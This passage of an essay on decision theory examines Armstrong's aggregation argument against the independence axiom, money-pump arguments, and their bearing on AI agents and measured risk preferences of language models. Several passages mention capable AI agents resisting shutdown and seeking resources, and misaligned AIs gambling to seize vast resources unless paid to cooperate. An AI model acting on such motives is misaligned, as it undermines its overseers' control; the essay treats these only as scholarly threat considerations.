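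One response is to let agents choose how far ahead to look. Thoma objects that Buchak's theory would then permit almost any series of choices, so we could no longer predict what an agent does from its attitude to risk. That is a serious problem for a theory meant to guide and explain behaviour. But Armstrong needs to show that the agent who refuses fifty bets one by one is inconsistent, and Thoma's objection doesn't show that.

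Sophisticated agents may end up aggregating anyway. Thoma notes that the backward reasoning fails if the agent never knows which bet will be the last. Wilkinson shows that it can also fail when other risks remain. If the half-SD agent still has one similar bet unresolved on day fifty, accepting another raises its score by 0.39, so it accepts. The backward reasoning then fails because it starts from a refusal on the last day.

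Zhao suggests considering everyone's decisions, not just those in a single life. He imagines an official choosing between a 50% chance of saving all 1,000 people with a disease and the certainty of saving 400. The half-SD agent takes the certain option if it faces this choice six times or fewer, and the gamble if it faces it more often. A single official may never see seven such outbreaks, but disease-control agencies around the world might see hundreds. Whether the official should take the gamble then depends on whether other agencies' decisions count as part of the same total, which Armstrong's conditions don't specify.

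### When there are too few decisions

Suppose a ticket costs 1 and gives a one-in-a-million chance of 2,000,000. Its mean net payoff is 1, with an SD of about 2,000. The half-SD agent needs a million independent tickets before the package scores above zero. Buying one a day, that would take about 2,700 years, and there would still be a 37% chance that none of the tickets wins. Armstrong's theorem guarantees 90% acceptance only at about 100 million tickets.

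The number of repetitions needed can be just as large when the stakes are modest but the gamble's advantage is slim. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101. He reports that eleven repetitions are enough for Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² to favour the gamble. Under that rule, however, eleven gambles are worth only about 1.1 cures, against 11 for the safe option. The gamble overtakes the safe option after about 320,000 repetitions. This correction supports Wilkinson's own claim that risk aversion can survive the long run.

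In the comments on his October post, Armstrong used insurance to illustrate what he thought were the limits of his argument. Household appliance insurance and health insurance both cost more than they return on average, but he expected an agent that meets his conditions to refuse the first and probably buy the second. Appliance failures are frequent and inexpensive enough for the losses to average out over a lifetime, while a serious illness may come only once.

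Armstrong went further in *In conclusion*, where he wrote that for extreme one-off events expected utility is "just another choice, rather than a logical necessity." His examples include the risk to humanity from a rogue AI and Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a small payment and promises an astronomical reward that you think is almost impossible. He argued that you would have to use expected utility if you expected to meet the mugger an immense number of times, but not otherwise.

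Another of his examples was the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI. Armstrong believed the good it could do grew much faster than its budget, so expected utility would favour spending its whole income on lottery tickets with huge jackpots. He said he would be "most disappointed" if the institute did this. For such cases, he preferred a rule that penalises enormous standard deviations as long as they are rare, and that merges into expected utility as extreme events become common.

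He also listed a version of the St Petersburg game, in which you toss a coin until it lands tails and the prize doubles with every head. If the prizes are in units of utility, the mean and variance are both infinite, so no limit K exists and Armstrong's theorem doesn't apply however many times you play.

Thoma concludes that a theory that matches expected utility on small gambles "offers no real alternative" to it. Wilkinson replies that the decisions on which the two differ may be the ones that matter most, such as Harry Truman's choice whether to use nuclear weapons against Japan. He points out that nobody would reject utilitarianism or Kantian ethics merely because the two agree about most everyday decisions.

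## What the argument shows about capable AI agents

Some writers on AI risk expect money pumps to push capable agents towards maximizing expected utility, and conclude that such agents are likely to seek resources and resist being shut down. Of the four axioms, independence is one of the harder ones to defend with money pumps, since an agent that violates it has several ways to avoid the loss.

### Paying to move a switch

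Yudkowsky's version of the argument turns the Allais choices into a game with a switch. At noon, a die roll has a 66% chance of ending the game. If the game continues, the switch determines whether you get $24,000 for certain (setting A) or a 33/34 chance of $27,000 (setting B). The switch starts at A. Before noon you are in effect choosing between 2A and 2B, so if you share the common preferences, you pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the game continues past noon, you are choosing between 1A and 1B, and you pay another penny to move it back. The switch is then where it started, and you have lost two cents. If the game ends at noon, you have lost one cent.

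The loss can be much larger than two cents. The half-SD agent would pay up to about $86 for the first move and $75 for the second.

*Money pumping* distinguishes two kinds of money pump. A strong pump returns an agent to exactly the assets and lotteries it started with, before any lottery has come due, so a trader can repeat it until the agent runs out of money. A weak pump returns the agent to where it would have been without trading, but some lotteries may have come due. Yudkowsky's pump is weak because the die roll at noon happens only once. Armstrong proved that an agent with consistent, complete and continuous preferences is immune to strong pumps exactly when its preferences are transitive. If its preferences are transitive, the agent is immune to weak pumps exactly when they also satisfy independence. An agent that violates only independence can therefore lose money once per set-up,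 but a trader can't repeat the same trades until the agent runs out of money.

An agent that looks ahead avoids even this loss. It knows before noon that it would move the switch back, so it never pays to move it. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a money pump that works on such agents. Applied to the Allais choices, the pump starts with the agent holding 2B. The agent knows that if the game continues past noon, someone will offer it $24,000 for its 33/34 chance of $27,000, and that it will accept, which turns its 2B into 2A. Since it prefers 2B, it will pay before noon to lock in 2B. The half-SD agent would pay up to about $86 for this, although it could have kept 2B for free by refusing the later offer.

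A resolute agent does refuse the later offer, because it planned to. Gustafsson considers six accounts of how an agent might stay resolute and rejects them all. If the agent still wants the $24,000 when the offer comes, refusing goes against its own preferences. If making the plan changed what it wants, it kept to the plan only by giving up the preferences it was supposed to be defending. If the plan left it unable to accept, it must have had a way of binding itself that wasn't in the original problem.

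These replies depend on the assumption that only the options an agent can still reach should affect its choice. Someone who rejects independence because they care about the whole spread of results has little reason to accept that. Even if resolute choice is irrational, it doesn't follow that no advanced AI will choose that way. If training produces an AI that sticks to its plans, a trader can't exploit it with this pump.

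Readers asked Armstrong whether his new conditions prevent money pumps. In the discussion under *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, he claimed only that an agent "cannot be repeatedly money-pumped." Another reader thought the two-penny trade would still work and asked for the maths. Armstrong said he would try, but that the calculation was complex because it had to cover all the bets he was likely to face. He added that nobody could money-pump him if he knew it was coming, because he would combine the bets and see the loss.

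For example, suppose the half-SD agent is playing two of Yudkowsky's games, both switched to B, and one survives noon while the other is still undecided. Moving the first game's switch back to A would add $24,000 to the agent's score, but leaving it at B adds about $25,800, because the total is already so uncertain that a little more risk hardly matters. The agent therefore leaves the switch alone, and the trader doesn't get a second payment. Once only the last game is left, however, the money pump works again.

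Gustafsson's argument and Armstrong's apply to different agents, although neither author makes this point. Gustafsson's money pump works against agents that plan around their own later choices, while Armstrong's aggregation argument constrains resolute agents, which stick to their earlier plans. Neither argument applies to a resolute agent that faces few gambles, or one gamble that outweighs the rest.

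### Can an agent care about the spread itself?

In *Why you must maximize expected utility*, Fallenstein (2012) is impressed by the penny trades but not fully convinced, because an agent might break independence only when nobody can take advantage. She defends the axiom without a trader, by asking what it takes to steer the future in a consistent direction. She imagines a perfect reasoner that decides in advance what to do in every conceivable situation, so it chooses only between complete plans. An "outcome" includes everything the reasoner cares about, so two plans that give the same probabilities to the same outcomes are equally good.

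In one of her examples, a powerful being called Omega invites you to bet on a coin. Correctly betting on heads wins $10,000, and correctly betting on tails wins $100. There is a 3% chance that Omega will be called away and cancel the game. You should bet on heads, because you would prefer that bet if Omega stays, and your bet makes no difference if it leaves.

The half-SD agent would bet on heads too. It disagrees with Fallenstein only when the options are closer, as in the Allais choices. It can also rank complete plans by their scores and pick the best, so imagining a single choice between plans doesn't rule it out. Fallenstein rules it out by claiming that an agent can't sensibly want one probability distribution rather than another. She argues that a 50% chance isn't a property of the world, and that an agent can only steer towards properties of the world. Anyone who values certainty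 for its own sake will reject this, and that seems to be the central disagreement.

She also doubts that repetition helps with the biggest decisions. On questions like how to save the world, she writes, "you're not going to face a series of independent, analogous scenarios." Armstrong had already exempted extreme one-off events from his argument. If her defence of independence succeeds, it applies to these cases, which his argument from aggregation can't cover.

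*On The Independence Axiom*, published in 2026, accepts Armstrong's argument within its own setting but objects that real agents make decisions in sequence, and that the results compound. That objection isn't enough by itself, because the resolute agent favoured in the essay also chooses a complete plan at the start. The essay's main argument uses a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond, who showed that agents must satisfy independence if they follow through on their plans and consider only what is still possible. The essay rejects the second condition but keeps the first. It says that Armstrong's assumptions exclude the cases where giving up independence matters most.

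In the comments on the 2026 essay, Wei Dai wrote that updateless decision theory came partly from asking what happens without independence. An updateless agent chooses the best policy for all the situations it might be in, and it keeps caring about the others after it learns which one is real. In 2009, Wei Dai had pointed out that uncertainty about who or where you are doesn't satisfy independence, and he wrote up the new theory two months later. But the write-up still used expected utility as a placeholder for handling uncertainty about mathematics, and he believes that problem remains open. An updateless agent can also choose its policy by expected utility, and then it breaks independence only if you look at its actions one at a time.

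### Agents with incomplete preferences

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that the theorems people cite don't show that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid strategies that are worse by their own preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, isn't about such strategies. Money-pump arguments are, but they depend on assumptions about how agents choose that Thornley thinks may be false.

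Thornley concentrated on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. The agent isn't indifferent between the two, because then the extra dollar would make it prefer the egg. A trader might get the agent to swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent can follow this rule without acting against any of its preferences, and the rule makes it immune to money pumps of this kind.

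An agent following the rule considers options that are no longer available, while Gustafsson's arguments rely on the assumption that an agent should ignore them. The disputes over completeness and independence therefore both depend on whether an agent should ignore such options. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms require completeness. This is true of the version of independence that expected utility theory needs, but Gustafsson also defends a weaker version without assuming completeness. That version rules out outright reversals like the Allais choices.

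Even those choices may not show that someone rejects independence. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes an analysis by the philosopher Isaac Levi in which people make the Allais choices without violating independence, because they can't compare the options.

Armstrong's 2009 argument doesn't help with incomplete preferences. His conditions require the agent to use a single scale to compare every positive-mean lottery with a sure return, and an agent that can't compare the egg with the album has no such scale.

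Armstrong's "unlosing agents" of 2014 start from much weaker assumptions. Such an agent can have incomplete, circular and dependent preferences, along with a rule not to lose pointlessly. It remembers its past choices and settles conflicts between its preferences only when they threaten to make it lose something. For example, it might prefer Oakland to San Francisco, San Jose to Oakland, and San Francisco to San Jose. It notices the circle and stays where it is instead of paying for taxis forever.

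As an unlosing agent faces more choices, it settles more of these conflicts and comes to resemble an expected-utility maximiser. Armstrong suggested that a maximiser is an unlosing agent that has faced every possible choice. But the utility function it ends up with depends on which choices came first, so you couldn't predict what an AI will want just from knowing that it is unlosing.

Armstrong repeated his aggregation argument about Pascal's mugging in the 2014 post. A commenter replied that repeated muggings wouldn't be independent. If you are unsure how likely muggers are to tell the truth, an error in your estimate affects every mugging at once.

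Few people other than Armstrong have used the aggregation argument. GreaterWrong lists seven posts and five comments that link to *Expected utility without the independence axiom*. At least four of the posts are by Armstrong, including his 2019 research agenda for turning a person's preferences into a utility function. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out the 2026 essay. The site also lists ten posts that link to *Money pumping*, including Thornley's 2023 criticism, which it doesn't list as linking to the aggregation post.

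### How current models choose

Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), tested whether language models have preferences that fit a utility function. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Larger models also gave lotteries utilities closer to the average utility of the lotteries' outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

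Newer models are also closer to risk neutrality. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the researchers count as perfect neutrality on this test. They think newer models are more consistent because those models are more likely to calculate the expected value and choose accordingly. Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It was more cautious and more sensitive to context, and its valuation shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the researchers presented the sure amounts together or separately.

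If that explanation is right, these models came to value even a single bet at its expected value without being exploited by a trader or adding up many gambles. But the experiment can't show whether a cautious model violates independence, because every gamble in it has even odds. The half-SD agent would value this gamble at 5 tokens, and so could an expected-utility maximiser for whom each extra token is worth less. Telling the two apart requires choices with different probabilities, like those of Allais.

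Other results fit expected utility less well. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility nor prospect theory, a standard model of human choice, captured the risk preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small model. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that most models could compare nearly all the options but often violated independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition on how other options affect a choice. Despite its name, this condition is separate from the independence axiom.

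### Cautious AI and many decisions

Some researchers want AI agents to be risk-averse. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proposal by Thornley and MacAskill to pay misaligned AIs to cooperate. A risk-neutral AI might turn down any affordable payment in favor of a small chance of seizing vast resources, while a risk-averse one would take the payment. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues trained four models to follow a written description of a cautious character with the utility function −exp(−0.01x), where x is in dollars. An agent with this utility function values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38.

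The training had mixed success. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, their best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original format. But on the Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of caution.

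Armstrong's argument suggests a reason to prefer this utility function to caution that violates independence, although none of these authors draws the connection. Suppose an agent can have $100 for certain or a 1% chance of $1 million. The exponential agent values the gamble at about $1, however large the prize, and takes the $100 each time. The half-SD agent also takes the $100 if offered the choice once. But if it faces 26 such choices with independent results and judges them together, it gambles every time, because the gambles together score about $6,300 and the sure payments total only $2,600. Repetition removes its caution and might also remove its willingness to accept a deal.

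Applying Armstrong's argument to an AI agent requires deciding whose decisions count towards the total. If an agent makes thousands of small purchases for one company, all the gains and losses fall on that company, and the argument applies directly. But suppose the agent serves a thousand customers, each of whom is offered the +2.5/−1 bet once. A customer who uses the half-SD rule would refuse. The company that runs the agent, applying the same rule to the total, would accept all thousand bets, and about half its customers would lose a dollar. Mikaelson and colleagues hold that agents should adopt the attitudes to risk that best serve their users' goals, which here means refusing. Thoma has also asked whose decisions to add up when artificial agents impose risks.

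Correlation between the results of copies of the same model can matter even more. If the 26 gambles on $1 million all depend on one event, the half-SD agent goes back to taking the sure payments. The copies' results might be correlated even on unrelated tasks, because a flaw in the model's judgement is likely to affect every copy. Running more copies would then reduce the relative spread much less than Armstrong's proof requires.
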